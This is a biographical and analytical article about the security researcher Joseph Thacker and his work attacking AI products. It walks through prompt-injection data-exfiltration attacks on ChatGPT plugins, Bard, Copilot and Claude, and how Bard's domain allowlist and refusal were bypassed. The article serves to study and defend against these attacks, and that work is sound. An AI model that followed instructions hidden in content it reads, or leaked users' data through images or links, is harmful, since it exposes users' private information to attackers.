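# Joseph Thacker (rez0): career of a bug bounty hunter and AI security researcher

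## Who is Joseph Thacker, and how did he become a bug bounty hunter?

Joseph Thacker, who goes by rez0 online, is an American security researcher. He makes his living as a bug bounty hunter, finding flaws in companies' software and reporting them to those companies for a reward. His best-known finds are in products built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. On his website he describes himself as an AI red teamer, someone who attacks AI systems with their owners' consent to find weak points before malicious attackers do. He advises startups, including Caido and Ethiack, which make tools for security testing, and he co-hosts a podcast for other hunters.

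Thacker became a full-time bug bounty hunter at the start of 2025, after roughly five years of hunting in his spare time while holding a salaried job. In *Huge Life Update and The Best of 2024*, he told his newsletter's readers that he had just worked his last day at AppOmni, a company that secures online business software. Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast announced him as its new co-host in *Episode 106*, released on 16 January 2025.

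The origin of the name rez0 is unclear. He was using it by January 2021, when he signed an essay with it, and he uses it on both platforms where he reports flaws.

### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty program is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its systems under set rules. Suppose an online shop opens a program. A hunter begins by reading its scope, the list of systems that outsiders may test. The scope includes the shop's website and subdomains but not the outside firm that handles its card payments, so the hunter does not test that firm's systems.

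Scope can depend on the hunter as well as the system. Wordfence (2024), a company that protects WordPress websites, lets hunters who have earned its "1337 Researcher" status report flaws in any WordPress add-on with more than 1,000 installations.

The hunter registers two accounts at the shop and places an order from each. The web address of the first account's invoice ends in 1041. Still logged in to the first account, the hunter changes the number to 1042, and the second account's invoice appears, with its name and home address. The server checks that the user is logged in, but not that the user is allowed to see the invoice. This is a common kind of access-control flaw called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), where changing an identifier in a request gives access to another user's data.

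Another common bug is cross-site scripting, or XSS. If the shop's review form accepts program code, an attacker can post a review that runs in every reader's browser as if the shop had written the code. The code can then act in the shop under the reader's name.

The hunter submits a report on the invoice flaw with the exact requests and an explanation of the harm. In triage, someone working for the program or the platform repeats the steps to check whether the flaw is real, new and serious. Many reports go no further. The triager may be unable to reproduce the flaw or may find that it is out of scope. Sometimes the behaviour is real but harmless, and the triager closes the report as "informational". If another hunter has already reported the flaw, the report is a duplicate and usually earns nothing.

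If the company accepts the report, it rates the bug's severity, usually from low to critical, by what an attacker could read, change or disrupt. Exposing one stranger's invoice would be minor, but invoice numbers run in sequence, so an attacker could try each one and collect every customer's address, which raises the rating.

Hunters and companies often disagree about this kind of flaw when the IDs are hard to guess. If the shop used long random codes instead of numbers, a company might argue that the missing check hardly matters because nobody could guess another customer's code. In August 2022 Thacker took the hunters' side in a post titled "IDORs with unpredictable IDs are valid vulnerabilities". There is a good case for his view, because codes leak through shared links, logs and other parts of the same site, and nothing else protects an invoice after its code has leaked.

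The company then pays the hunter. Another hunter, Hx007, received a first bounty of $1,500 for an authorization bypass, the same kind of flaw as the one in the shop. In a July 2026 proposal, Thacker asked the US government to fund rewards for flaws in hospitals, water utilities and other critical infrastructure, much of which no bounty program covers. He suggested $1,000 to $2,000 for a high-severity flaw and $2,000 to $5,000 for a critical one. He thought this was enough to make the work worthwhile, though he added that more would be better.

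Most of Thacker's reports have gone through HackerOne and Bugcrowd, companies that run bug bounty programs for other organisations. They publish the rules, take in the reports and handle much of the triage. Bugcrowd launched its first programs in 2012, according to SC Magazine, so the business was about eight years old when Thacker joined it.

In *Bug bounty isn't dying. It's the future*, Thacker (2021) compared bug bounty programs, which invite strangers to attack a company's systems, with the usual alternative, penetration tests, in which a company hires a few specialists to attack its systems for a fixed period. A penetration test misses problems that arise after it ends. In Thacker's example, a developer accidentally exposes the customer database to the internet two days after the testers finish, and nobody notices until the next test. A bug bounty program keeps running, and it draws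 on dozens or hundreds of people with different skills, while a penetration test typically has one to three testers.

He also argued for bug bounties on financial grounds. A company pays the same fee for a penetration test whether or not the testers find anything, while a bounty program with no findings costs only a small retainer to the platform. He thought paying by result made hunters try harder, and that a legal reward gave people who stumble on a flaw a reason to report it when they might otherwise sell it.

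The argument is persuasive from the company's side, but paying only for results puts the risk on the hunter, who earns nothing for searches that find no bugs or reports that turn out to be duplicates. Thacker was enthusiastic anyway, and called bug bounties "an amazing way to learn on real world assets".

### From mechanical engineering to security

Thacker was studying mechanical engineering at the University of Kentucky when he switched to computer science in his junior year, he said in an October 2023 podcast interview, Bug Bounty Reports Discussed's *AI and hacking*. He then moved into security engineering, took a master's degree in cybersecurity and worked in managed detection and response, a service in which an outside team monitors a client's computers for break-ins and responds to them. After that, he researched attacks on online business software at AppOmni.

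Other sources support parts of this account. In HackerOne's *Hacker AFK*, an interview apparently from 2022, he mentioned his computer science degree and said that "hacking" had first meant throwing a project together quickly, as at a student hackathon, and had nothing to do with security. SecureWorld's *About the Speaker*, an undated conference biography, describes a Joseph Thacker who was a senior security consultant at the consulting firm Crowe, with a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in cybersecurity and information assurance. He worked as a security engineer and analyst and helped build up one of Crowe's security programs. The biography doesn't mention the handle rez0, but the name, degrees and type of work all fit, so this is very likely the same man.

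The only evidence for the mechanical engineering and the detection work is a summary of the 2023 interview, so the details may be slightly off. It is also unclear whether he ever worked as a software engineer. The SecureWorld biography credits its Thacker with "experience in software development", which could equally mean a software job or the programming that a security engineer does as part of the job.

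In the same interview, Thacker recommended that people who want to learn the field combine defensive work with bounty hunting, as he had done. Defensive work could plausibly help a bounty hunter, because someone who has spent months watching for break-ins knows which systems a company tends to forget about. Bounty hunting also seems to have added to what he knew from his job. In the 2021 essay, he wrote that the lead web application tester at his previous job had never heard of template injection, an attack in which a web server runs an attacker's text as code. He did not blame his colleague, since nobody can know every part of so large a field, and he used the story to argue for hiring a crowd.

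Thacker started hunting bugs in or around 2020. In *The Future of Bug Bounty*, a draft dated 15 February 2026, Thacker (2026) wrote that he had been "doing this for six years" and recalled grinding out reports on HackerOne in 2021. The January 2021 essay fits this timeline, since its author already knew the business first-hand. His first paid report and the amount it earned him are not on record.

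### Going wide

With limited time, a bug bounty hunter can either study one application for days to learn its inner workings or look briefly at many systems in the hope that one is unguarded. Thacker's hacking partner JD, a cardiologist who hunts under the name xssdoctor, prefers the first approach. In an account Thacker published in July 2026, JD wrote that Thacker tended to "go wide", looking for neglected areas that most hunters would skip and chaining odd behaviours together.

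Thacker spent about twenty minutes of the 2023 interview on this style. On the invented shop, it would go roughly like this. A script first collects every host, meaning every separately named server, that belongs to the shop. There may be hundreds besides the main site, and one is a portal for business partners that the shop stopped using years ago. Its front page is blank, but a web server can hold pages that nothing links to, which a hunter can find by guessing their addresses. So a second script takes a word list, a file of thousands of likely names such as "admin", "backup" and "export", and requests each one in turn. Hunters call this fuzzing. Nearly every request returns an error, but the request for "backup" returns a list of files, because whoever set up the server forgot to switch directory listings off. One of the files contains customer records.

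Thacker builds his own word lists. A standard list, free to download, finds what every other hunter using it has already found. A custom list might include the names of the shop's products or abbreviations its developers use, and so find pages that nobody else has requested. This method also produces a lot of text to sift. That may be why Thacker wrote a series of posts, running into early 2021, on command-line tools such as grep, which finds the lines in a file that match a pattern.

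He explained this approach to HackerOne by saying that bug hunting takes a lot of luck, "but you can control how many times ...". A bigger or better word list gives a hunter another roll, and so does another website. Hunters also have time for more rolls if they dawdle less and follow fewer unproductive leads.

A made-up example shows why this can pay. Suppose the shop has 600 hosts, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of having an overlooked flaw worth a reward. A hunter who checks one host will almost certainly find nothing, but one who checks all 600 can expect to find 600 × 1/200 = 3 flaws and has about a 95% chance (1 − (199/200)^600) of finding at least one.

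Duplicates spoil the picture somewhat. If other hunters have already reported half of all such flaws, the expected number that pay drops to 1.5, and at $1,500 each the search is worth $2,250 on average. The chance that it earns nothing at all is now (399/400)^600, about 22%. In general

expected income = n × p × q × b

where n is the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt turns up a real flaw, q the chance that nobody has reported it yet, and b the average bounty. Thacker's advice works on the first three of these. More websites and fewer rabbit holes raise n. A better word list raises p, and if it is a list that nobody else has, it raises q as well.

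With these figures, each host is worth $3.75 on average (1/200 × 1/2 × $1,500). A hunter who values an hour at $75 therefore profits if each host takes less than three minutes of attention. That would be difficult by hand, but it is easy with scripts that send the requests and flag only the unusual responses.

The sum treats the hosts as independent, but a company often builds many sites from one template, so a flaw is present on all of them or on none. The average stays the same but the results vary more, and a program may well pay only once for a mistake that recurs on fifty hosts. The value of q can also be much lower than one half. When Thacker and JD later gave this kind of search to AI agents, the early results, from agents that had not logged in to the sites, were mostly duplicates and informational findings. Thacker had a salary until the end of his time at AppOmni, which must have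 made such periods with few payouts easier to bear.

### His record

Thacker says he has submitted more than 1,400 vulnerabilities through HackerOne and Bugcrowd. That is four or five reports a week over about six years, and he had a full-time job for most of that time. One would expect that volume from someone who looks for bugs across many targets.

"Submitted" covers every report sent in, including any that triagers closed as duplicates or as harmless. A hunter writing in Bugcrowd's *Breaking things for fun and profit* notes that "not every submission is accepted", and the share that is accepted varies a good deal between hunters. Thacker's biography on the Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast website gives a different figure, saying that he has "contributed to over 1,000 security findings". The biography may just be older, or its count may be stricter. Neither figure comes from the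 platforms or is broken down into paid, duplicate and rejected reports, so the number of flaws that companies accepted from him is uncertain.

His awards come from live hacking events, invitation-only contests in which selected hackers test one company's systems for a short period. Thacker reports that he has won Most Valuable Hacker, the prize for the best individual performance, at Google's events, and many "Best Team" awards at HackerOne's. These awards are better evidence of the quality of his work than the count is, because his reports compete against those of other invited hackers on the same systems, but both the awards and the count come from his own website. He was probably attending such events by 2022, since HackerOne illustrated its interview with a photograph labelled H1-702, the name of its Las Vegas event. In April 2026, he and his co-host Justin Gardner devoted an episode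 of Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast to what they had learned at a live hacking event in Korea.

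## How did his work turn to AI between 2022 and 2025?

Thacker came to AI through a hobby, making pictures with an image generator in 2022. A year later he was finding flaws in Google's AI products, and by the time he left AppOmni he was a Principal AI Engineer.

### Research at AppOmni

AppOmni sells security to organisations that use software as a service (SaaS), which is software they rent online. These customers cannot fix the software's code, which runs on someone else's servers, but they control its settings, such as who may log in, what each user may see and which outside programs may connect. AppOmni checks those settings for mistakes and watches for signs of an attack.

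The company also has a research team, AppOmni Labs, that looks for flaws in the rented software itself. Thacker did this work as an offensive security engineer. The date he joined is not on record, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gave his title as senior offensive security engineer when it collected predictions for 2024. The job was evidently similar to bug hunting, but salaried. AppOmni's *Lead Offensive Security Engineer*, an advertisement for a similar post, lists original research into flaws, disclosing them responsibly and using the results to improve AppOmni's product.

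Thacker described one piece of this research in *Admin Account Takeover Leads to Full SSO Compromise During AO Labs Research*, which he probably wrote in late 2022 or early 2023. He had taken over the login system of a large service provider he did not name. The provider used Okta, which lets people sign in once to open many applications. While using the provider's site normally, he noticed a request that updated an account's email address and identified the account by an ID. A colleague gave him an ID to test with, and he used it to change the colleague's details. This was an IDOR, though an attacker would have needed the victim's ID, which was hard to obtain.

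He guessed that the server pasted the ID into a longer web address and sent the result to Okta from an administrator's account. If so, he could redirect the request by adding "../", which means "go up one folder", to the ID. He tried "/../me", which required no user's ID because "me" stands for the account making the request. The server returned the details of the administrator's account, and because the request was an update, it also replaced that account's email address with his own. He logged in as the administrator, which gave him control over more than 200,000 users and staff and 23 applications. He took a screenshot as proof, logged out and restored the account. The provider fixed the flaw within a few days.

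### From pictures to plugins

The index of Thacker's website suggests roughly when his attention shifted to AI. He filed one post under AI in 2022, thirteen in 2023 and fourteen in 2024. The 2022 post, dated 29 September, is a guide to making AI art. He also told HackerOne in an interview that he used the image generator Midjourney for fun and to make other hackers' profile pictures. He expected AI to change many kinds of work, and hoped people could harness it "without causing harm".

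In February 2023 Thacker wrote about using ChatGPT as a hacking aid, and he soon began hacking ChatGPT itself. On 23 March, OpenAI began to add plugins, which its *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes as tools that help the chatbot get current information, run computations or use other companies' services. Within two weeks, the blogger Tsai (2023) quoted Thacker's announcement that "there are over 80 secret plugins". Thacker had found them while probing the interface that programs use to reach ChatGPT. The find seems to have revealed OpenAI's plans but no one's private data.

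Plugins also made prompt injection much more dangerous. In this kind of attack, a model follows instructions hidden in text it reads. In *From Theory to Reality* (2023), Thacker explained an attack by another security researcher, Johann Rehberger. A user asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page. ChatGPT follows hidden instructions on the page to find a password-reset email with one plugin and send its contents to the attacker with another. The attacker can then take over the user's other accounts.

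Thacker pointed out that an assistant can be unsafe even if only its owner can use it, because an attacker's instructions can be placed in an advertisement that the assistant later reads. He advised developers not to combine tools that read the web with tools that have access to sensitive data. The advice is sound, but it limits what assistants can do, and much of their appeal is that they can read things and then act on them. The post ended with an offer of security testing by Thacker and Justin Gardner, his future co-host.

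### Google Bard

In June 2023 both men applied to LLM bugSWAT, a live hacking event for Google's AI products with fewer than 20 places. Google accepted them, and Thacker got permission to bring a third hacker, Roni Carta, known as Lupin. Carta (2024) describes their findings in detail in *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*.

Thacker had already found a flaw in Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Bard could describe pictures that users uploaded. Each request included the path to the stored picture, but Bard did not check who owned the picture. When Thacker uploaded a picture from one account and copied its path into a request from a second account, Bard described it. Since Bard could also read text in pictures, an attacker could have used the flaw to read a victim's screenshots of emails or notes.

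This is the same flaw as the invoice one in the invented shop, and finding it took no special knowledge of language models. Carta compares it to a mailbox that gives access to the neighbours' letters. That overstates it a little, because the path ended in twenty apparently random characters and an attacker would first have had to obtain it. Thacker had written about this kind of unpredictable identifier a year earlier.

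In August, the hunters met Google's engineers in a Las Vegas hotel suite. Thacker asked how Google's cloud console signed its requests, to find out whether he could forge a signature. An engineer looked at the code and found that the secret key was an ordinary sentence that someone had written into it. The engineers debated in front of the hunters whether this deserved a reward, since an outsider probably couldn't have guessed the sentence. Google eventually paid $1,000. Carta also found that repeating the signature a million times in one request kept the server busy for 109 seconds, which earned $1,000, plus $5,000 for the "Coolest Bug of the Event".

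The largest reward that Carta lists came in September, after Google extended the contest. Google announced that Bard could now access users' Gmail, Docs and Drive, and Thacker messaged Carta about it 20 minutes later. Carta and Gardner, who were in Japan, started working on it. Carta noticed that Bard could format its answers and thought of using images to steal data. To show an image, a browser sends a request to the image's web address. If Bard wrote the text of an email into that address, the browser would send the email to whoever ran the server.

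Bard's page accepted images only from a list of approved domains, most of them Google's. Gardner noticed that one of these, googleusercontent.com, also hosts servers that Google's cloud customers rent, and set one up. Bard then refused prompts that mentioned the domain. Gardner got around this with a www.google.com address that forwards visitors elsewhere, and the pair disguised part of their server's name by writing some letters as codes. Bard copied the latest email into the image address, and the browser sent it to their server. Google paid $20,000, plus $1,337 for the third-coolest bug of the event.

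Meanwhile, Thacker, Rehberger and another researcher, Kai Greshake, had found much the same flaw. In *Beyond the Blog* (2023), Thacker says they found it less than 24 hours after the launch. Their attack was more realistic because it put the instructions in a Google Doc. The prompt that Carta published was typed into Bard, and no victim would type it. Rehberger explains in *Hacking Google Bard* that an attacker could instead share a document with a victim and wait for Bard to read it.

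In *Hacking Google Bard*, the programmer Simon Willison described this as the first reported prompt injection attack to exploit Bard's new access to personal documents. He thought such attacks were inevitable in any system that combines private data with text from untrusted sources. Google said it had fixed the problem.

According to Carta, the three earned $50,000 in total at the event. Thacker came first, Carta second and Gardner third, but how they divided the money is not on record. The rewards Carta lists add up to $28,337, so the other $21,663 came from elsewhere, presumably in part from Thacker's picture flaw. Carta (2025), in *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code*, also reports that the group won the Most Valuable Hacker award on a later trip to Las Vegas. This account gives some support to the awards Thacker claims on his website, though it comes from a teammate.

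By the autumn of 2023, Thacker had become a commentator on AI security as well as a bug hunter. Google asked for his feedback on its rules for rewarding reports of AI flaws before publishing the rules. About an hour of his 87-minute October interview with Bug Bounty Reports Discussed was on AI, including prompt injection and the difficulty of keeping a model's instructions separate from the data it reads.

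### Assistants that log in for their users

He was Principal AI Engineer at AppOmni by the time he appeared on AppSec AIwaves' *The Role of AI in Application Security*, an undated podcast interview. His exact duties are unclear, but he may have worked on the generative AI that AppOmni has added to its product, which includes a chat feature. In the interview, he said that even basic AI code scanners could be surprisingly good at finding flaws, but that it was very hard to get from decent results to fully validated findings that a large company could rely on.

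In his own time, he gave a TEDx talk on AI hacking agents and wrote often about AI products. In April 2024 he looked at the Rabbit r1, a handheld AI assistant that could use services such as Spotify for its owner. Many services support OAuth, which lets users log in at the service itself and give an assistant limited access without sharing their password. Rabbit instead had users log in through a remote computer that the company ran.

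In *Rabbit r1* (2024), Thacker raised three objections to the device. Rabbit's staff could misuse customers' accounts. Software that records keystrokes on the remote computers could capture passwords, including the Google or Facebook passwords that people use to log in to other sites. An attacker who broke into Rabbit's system might reach every customer's accounts at once. Thacker was still excited about the device, and acknowledged that some services offered no safer way to connect. He suggested that buyers set up separate accounts for it.

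Two months later, Android Authority's *Thought the Rabbit R1 saga couldn't get worse?* (2024) reported that other researchers had found a flaw that let attackers read every response any r1 had ever given. The flaw supported his general worry about trusting one young company with so much, but it did not confirm his specific objections to the login method, because the cause was access keys exposed in Rabbit's code.

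In *The Three Categories of AI Agent Auth* (2024), Thacker predicted how AI agents would log in on people's behalf. He expected Apple and Google to dominate the consumer market because their phones already connect to people's apps. He thought login companies such as Okta might let workplace agents carry a task across several programs. He expected enthusiasts to give an agent access to their computer and accounts until something better came along. He wrote more about who would control access than about how to make it safe.

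Engineers were still working on the problem two years later. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose authors include employees of OpenAI and Okta, proposes extending OAuth and other existing standards instead of inventing new ones. Thacker had asked for "innovation in the auth industry", but he had also named OAuth as the safer choice for the r1.

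### "Defining Real AI Risks"

Thacker published *Defining Real AI Risks* (2024) on 19 May, as members of OpenAI's alignment team were leaving the company. He was responding to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who had both dismissed fears about AI. Thacker agreed that a language model alone could not do massive harm, but he thought the two men had overlooked what people could do with a model connected to other code and powerful tools. He argued that AI is a form of leverage that gives more power to everyone, including malicious people.

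He divided the dangers into alignment, safety and security. Alignment concerned AI systems whose goals conflict with humanity's. He found it implausible that such a system would kill millions of people "even in the next 10-15 years", but he saw some chance that a model would learn to improve itself repeatedly, with unpredictable results. Safety included terrorists using AI hacking agents against critical infrastructure, fatal errors in emergency dispatch, easier access to instructions for weapons, and biased decisions. Security covered prompt injection and mass phishing.

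Seven months earlier, in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (2023), he had defined these categories differently, using "AI security" for the whole field and "AI safety" for preventing models from saying harmful things. The new categories overlap, since he puts prompt injection under safety when it disrupts emergency dispatch and under security when it hijacks a weapon.

His most debatable claim was that pushing for alignment "might be a bit pointless". He expected open models, which anyone can download and modify, to become about as strong as the best closed ones. People can train the safeguards out of an open model, so a badly aligned model would always be available. This is a reasonable argument about deliberate misuse, because a criminal can choose whichever model will help.

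The argument is much weaker against alignment in general. Thacker himself thought the danger depends on what a model is connected to. If so, it matters a great deal whether the model in an emergency dispatch centre does what its operators intend, however many bad models exist elsewhere. Removing safeguards also mainly makes a model more obedient to its user, which is a different problem from a model with goals of its own. If one rogue system might be enough for a disaster, as Thacker could reply, that is a reason for more work on making alignment methods cheap and reliable enough for every developer to use.

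He described himself as "e/acc at heart", meaning he sympathised with effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress. He opposed pausing AI development, but called it "incorrect and unkind" to mock people who worried about the risks of AI.

His views then changed, though it is hard to say how much. In his January 2025 newsletter, Thacker wrote that Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast had "fundamentally changed the way I view AI safety/security". In the interview, Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI could surpass humans within the decade and that AI companies were doing too little to keep foreign states from stealing their models. Thacker did not say which part persuaded him. Since the interview came out after Thacker's post on AI risks, the post may not reflect what he believed by 2025.

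### Leaving AppOmni

By late 2024 Thacker had several sources of work besides his job. He had launched an AI consulting business in September, according to his newsletter's archive, and had built Shift, an AI plugin for hackers. He spent more time on Google's bug bounty program that year than on any other, and went to a live hacking event in Spain through it. His newsletter was about to get its first sponsor, Haize Labs, which sells automated testing of AI applications.

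His last day at AppOmni was 17 January 2025. He told his newsletter readers that leaving was hard because he loved the company and had referred many of its employees, but that he was "pursuing my dreams/passions". He now called himself a "Solo Founder" as well as a full-time hunter. He did not discuss money, but his other work presumably made it easier to give up a salary.

Thacker had appeared on the Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast before he became its co-host. He was a guest on *AI + Hacking with Daniel Miessler and Rez0* (2023), and in December 2024 he ran an episode himself, *CTBB Hijacked* (2024), in which he interviewed Rehberger about attacks on AI applications. The notes for that episode still listed Gardner and another hacker, Teknogeek, as the hosts. Five weeks later, in Thacker's first episode as co-host, he talked with Gardner about his plans and about a set of test problems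 from XBOW, a company that builds AI hacking agents.

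## How does he test AI applications, and what has he found?

On 25 February 2025, less than six weeks after leaving AppOmni, Thacker published "How to Hack AI Agents and Applications", a long guide to attacking AI products. He uses "AI application" to mean software that uses a language model as a feature. Besides the model, such software includes the data the model reads, the tools it can use (such as a web browser or a database), and the page that displays its answers. Most of the flaws he describes are in these other parts.

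He announced the guide in a newsletter also titled *How to Hack AI Agents and Applications*, where he said he had asked the leading models to review his draft. Most of the reviews focused on AI safety or standard lists of risks, but Grok 3's included two or three attacks that he added.

### Looking for a way in and a way out

Thacker tells beginners to use language models constantly until they can steer them, because a tester often has to persuade a model to do something its developer did not intend. When he tests an application, he starts by finding out what the model can read. He tries to get it to reveal its system prompt, the developer's instructions, which are normally hidden from users and often describe what the application can do. He checks whether the model takes in web pages, images, emails or company documents, and whether an outsider could change any of them.

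He then looks for any way data could leave the application. For example, the model might be able to display an image from an outside server, write a link for the user to click, or send an email.

He also tries ordinary web attacks through the model. Suppose the invented shop adds a chatbot that answers questions about orders. A tester logs in to the first account and asks the chatbot for invoice 1042, which belongs to the second. If the chatbot searches the database with its own unlimited access, it may return the invoice. This is the old access-control flaw, reached through a chatbot, and the shop can fix it by giving the chatbot only the customer's access.

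Other flaws are specific to AI products. For example, a company may have let a public chatbot search its internal documents. An attacker can also hide instructions in a picture, or in invisible characters that a model can still read. Thacker tells hunters to include screenshots and videos in their reports because a model may respond differently to the same prompt each time.

### What counts as prompt injection?

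Thacker defines prompt injection as "when untrusted data enters an AI system". The term more commonly refers to a model following instructions hidden in that data.

The two definitions differ on harmless text. If a friend emails that dinner is at eight and an assistant summarises the message, untrusted data has entered an AI system, but nobody has attacked anything and no bounty program would pay for a report of it. Thacker departs from his own definition when he discusses a model that reads server logs, because he treats injection as occurring only if an attacker plants a hostile message.

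His definition works better as a description of exposure to attack. Read that way, it helps testers, because any place where outsiders' text gets in is worth checking, even if nobody has abused it yet. It also leads to his conclusion that an application is free of the risk only if its model reads nothing but vetted data, a condition no chatbot meets.

He rates the risk by how likely untrusted data is to get in and how much harm it can do. A chatbot without tools rates very low on both, because its user would have to paste in hostile text, perhaps without noticing the invisible characters in it, and the worst result is that its output misleads that user. For a model that reads server logs and opens tickets for the company's staff, Thacker rates the likelihood as low, since an attacker must trigger an error that contains the hostile text, but the harm as high, since the attacker can then create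 tickets inside the company.

"Low" seems too optimistic for a public website, because anyone can request a page that does not exist, and many servers copy the requested address into their logs. The scales are still useful for thinking about new features. Web browsing makes injection more likely, while displaying images makes it more harmful because it gives attackers a way to get data out.

### Is the injection itself the flaw?

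Thacker wrote in the guide that prompt injection can be a vulnerability itself or just the "delivery mechanism" for an ordinary one. If a hunter uses a chatbot to reach another customer's invoice, for example, the vulnerability is the missing access check. Prompt injection is the only vulnerability when a web page causes a shopping assistant to recommend only one brand.

Nine months later, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (2025), he estimated that about 95% of the time, injection is just the delivery mechanism and the real flaw is what the application lets the model do afterward. He described three attacks on an assistant that reads email. Each starts with the same kind of hostile message, but the stolen data leaves through an image, an outgoing email or a web request, and each route needs its own fix. Some companies saw "prompt injection" in several reports and treated them as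 duplicates, which he said was costing him and his friends money. He advised hunters to name the specific flaw, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

He allowed some exceptions. For example, an attacker could put text in a company's logs that persuades the AI security analyst reading them not to raise an alert about a break-in. The company could prevent this only by having a person review everything, which would defeat the purpose of the AI analyst.

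His friend Daniel Miessler, a security writer, disagreed the next day in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025). Miessler argued that a model's inability to tell instructions from data is a vulnerability even if developers have to accept it. He compared it to the Pope's need to walk among crowds, which is dangerous even though the job requires it. He warned that people who treat a weakness as inherent stop looking for designs that avoid it. But he agreed that a bounty report should show a specific attack and its impact.

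The theft in Thacker's examples requires both a model that follows a stranger's instructions and an exit, meaning a way for the data to leave, so removing either would stop it. Thacker calls the exit the root cause because a developer can close it today. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to fix and what to pay for, but closing the exits doesn't fix the model. Even with all three closed, a hostile email could still make the assistant give its user a false summary. The 95% figure is Thacker's impression, not a count.

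### Who should fix what?

Thacker divides responsibility for AI applications much as cloud companies divide it with their customers. The model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is responsible for training and for the model's basic behaviour. The application developer is responsible for logins, permissions, stored data, tools, and what the page does with the model's output. The two share responsibility for making the model resist manipulation. The provider can train it to resist, and the developer can choose a suitable model, write careful instructions, and filter what goes in and out. Users have to behave responsibly, follow their employers' rules, and report flaws. A company that makes both a model and a chatbot, as OpenAI does, has both sets of duties.

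Thacker warns hunters about jailbreaks because of this division. He defines a jailbreak as getting a model to produce output that goes against the application developer's wishes or policy. Most bounty programs reject jailbreaks they haven't asked for, because a company that builds on someone else's model can filter some requests but cannot retrain the model. He tells hunters to submit jailbreaks to model providers' contests instead.

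In a post on Bugcrowd's website, bugcrowdhack3rs noted that people often use "jailbreak" for direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types to the model. Thacker's own guide is not quite consistent, since he lists an image generator that produces nudity on request as prompt injection, though it fits his definition of a jailbreak. A simpler way to tell the two apart, which fits most of his examples, is whether the attack hurts anyone other than the person typing.

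### One attack, step by step

An attacker emails a user whose assistant summarises their inbox. The email contains instructions to add an image to the summary and put private information from the other emails into the image's web address. When the user later asks for a summary, the assistant follows those instructions. As in the attack on Bard, the browser sends the private information to the attacker when it requests the image, without the user clicking anything.

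The attack enters through the inbox, which anyone can write to, and data leaves when the page loads an image. The application's developer should fix the flaw because they let the page load images from anywhere. The model provider could make the model harder to fool but could not stop the page from loading those images.

Many of the mitigations in Thacker's guide would only make this attack less likely to work. They include firmer instructions in the system prompt, filters for known phrases, separate models that detect injection, and a more resistant main model. An attacker can reword the email until it gets through. Restricting the assistant to data that its user may see would not help, because the user may read every email in the inbox. Limiting how many tools the assistant can use in one turn might not help either, since the browser, not a tool, fetches the image.

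The attack chain fails if the page blocks outside images, asks the user before loading them, or loads them only from a short list of trusted domains. That list has to be stricter than the one Carta and Gardner bypassed in Bard.

Researchers have found similar flaws in widely used products. Willison described EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker instruct Copilot to collect private data and put it in a link's address. Thacker lists a $500 reward for a 2026 report that supply-chain management software leaked data through images.

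His fixes for the other two exits have been harder to get right. To stop an assistant from emailing secrets to an attacker, he would make the user approve every outgoing message, but people approve things carelessly. Willison reported on an August 2026 Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid developers each encountered one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Approving emails is a different task, but a user who had to do it all day would probably get careless too.

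One of Thacker's suggestions was to let the model visit only web addresses that the user has supplied. Anthropic gave Claude a looser version of this rule, which also allowed search results and links on pages that Claude had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had used those links to steal data. Paul built a site on which Claude could spell out its user's name one letter at a time by choosing which links to follow. Thacker's stricter rule would have blocked this attack. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on pages it had fetched.

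Thacker called continual testing "the most important mitigation of all". Testing can show developers which defences fail, but it does not replace those defences, and he had a commercial interest in promoting it. In the guide, he invites readers to hire him for penetration tests, recommends SPLX, Haize Labs and Whitecircle for automated safety testing, and praises models from Gray Swan for resisting attacks. These recommendations may be good, but they are not independent. Haize Labs was sponsoring his newsletter that quarter, and the issue that announced the guide carried a sponsored item from Gray Swan. Thacker also lists himself on his website as an adviser to SPLX, which another company has since acquired, though it is unclear whether he was advising it when he wrote the guide.

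### No complete fix

Thacker says repeatedly in the guide that prompt injection has no complete fix. Yet he also compares it to SQL injection, an attack in which text entered on a website runs as a database command. Database makers offer parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from users' text, but developers have to use them. He argues that developers must likewise help prevent prompt injection.

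David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this kind of comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A database treats commands and data differently, so a parameterised query can guarantee that a user's text never runs as a command. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no boundary between commands and data. Prompt injection may therefore never have an equivalent fix.

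He suggested thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its special privileges. Developers should assume that an attacker may gain control of any tool the model can use, and should limit those tools with ordinary code. A model reading a stranger's email, for example, should have no more privileges than the stranger. If the remaining risk is too great, the task may not suit a language model.

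This criticism applies only partly to Thacker, who used the comparison to explain who does which job and never promised a fix. Still, a developer who took the comparison literally might look for the equivalent of a parameterised query, and there isn't one. The two men give similar practical advice. Both think little of filters for known phrases, and by November 2025 Thacker was also telling developers to rely on the application's design before relying on a list of rules for the model.

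His claim that there is "no complete fix" still holds in 2026, although the best models have become much harder to fool. In June, Willison wrote about a challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by emailing an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Every attempt failed. In August, Anthropic published a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", where an automatic check replaces the user's approval. None of 720 injection attempts, based on 72 scenarios, succeeded against three recent Claude models.

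The result is strong, but it doesn't rule out rare successes. An attack that works once in 250 tries would have about a 6% chance of failing 720 times in a row. Attackers also look for cases that testers missed. Later that month, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that used malicious code inside a downloaded archive and, he said, worked 80% of the time. Willison accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed instructions from the attacker's website, but the attacker's code still ran.

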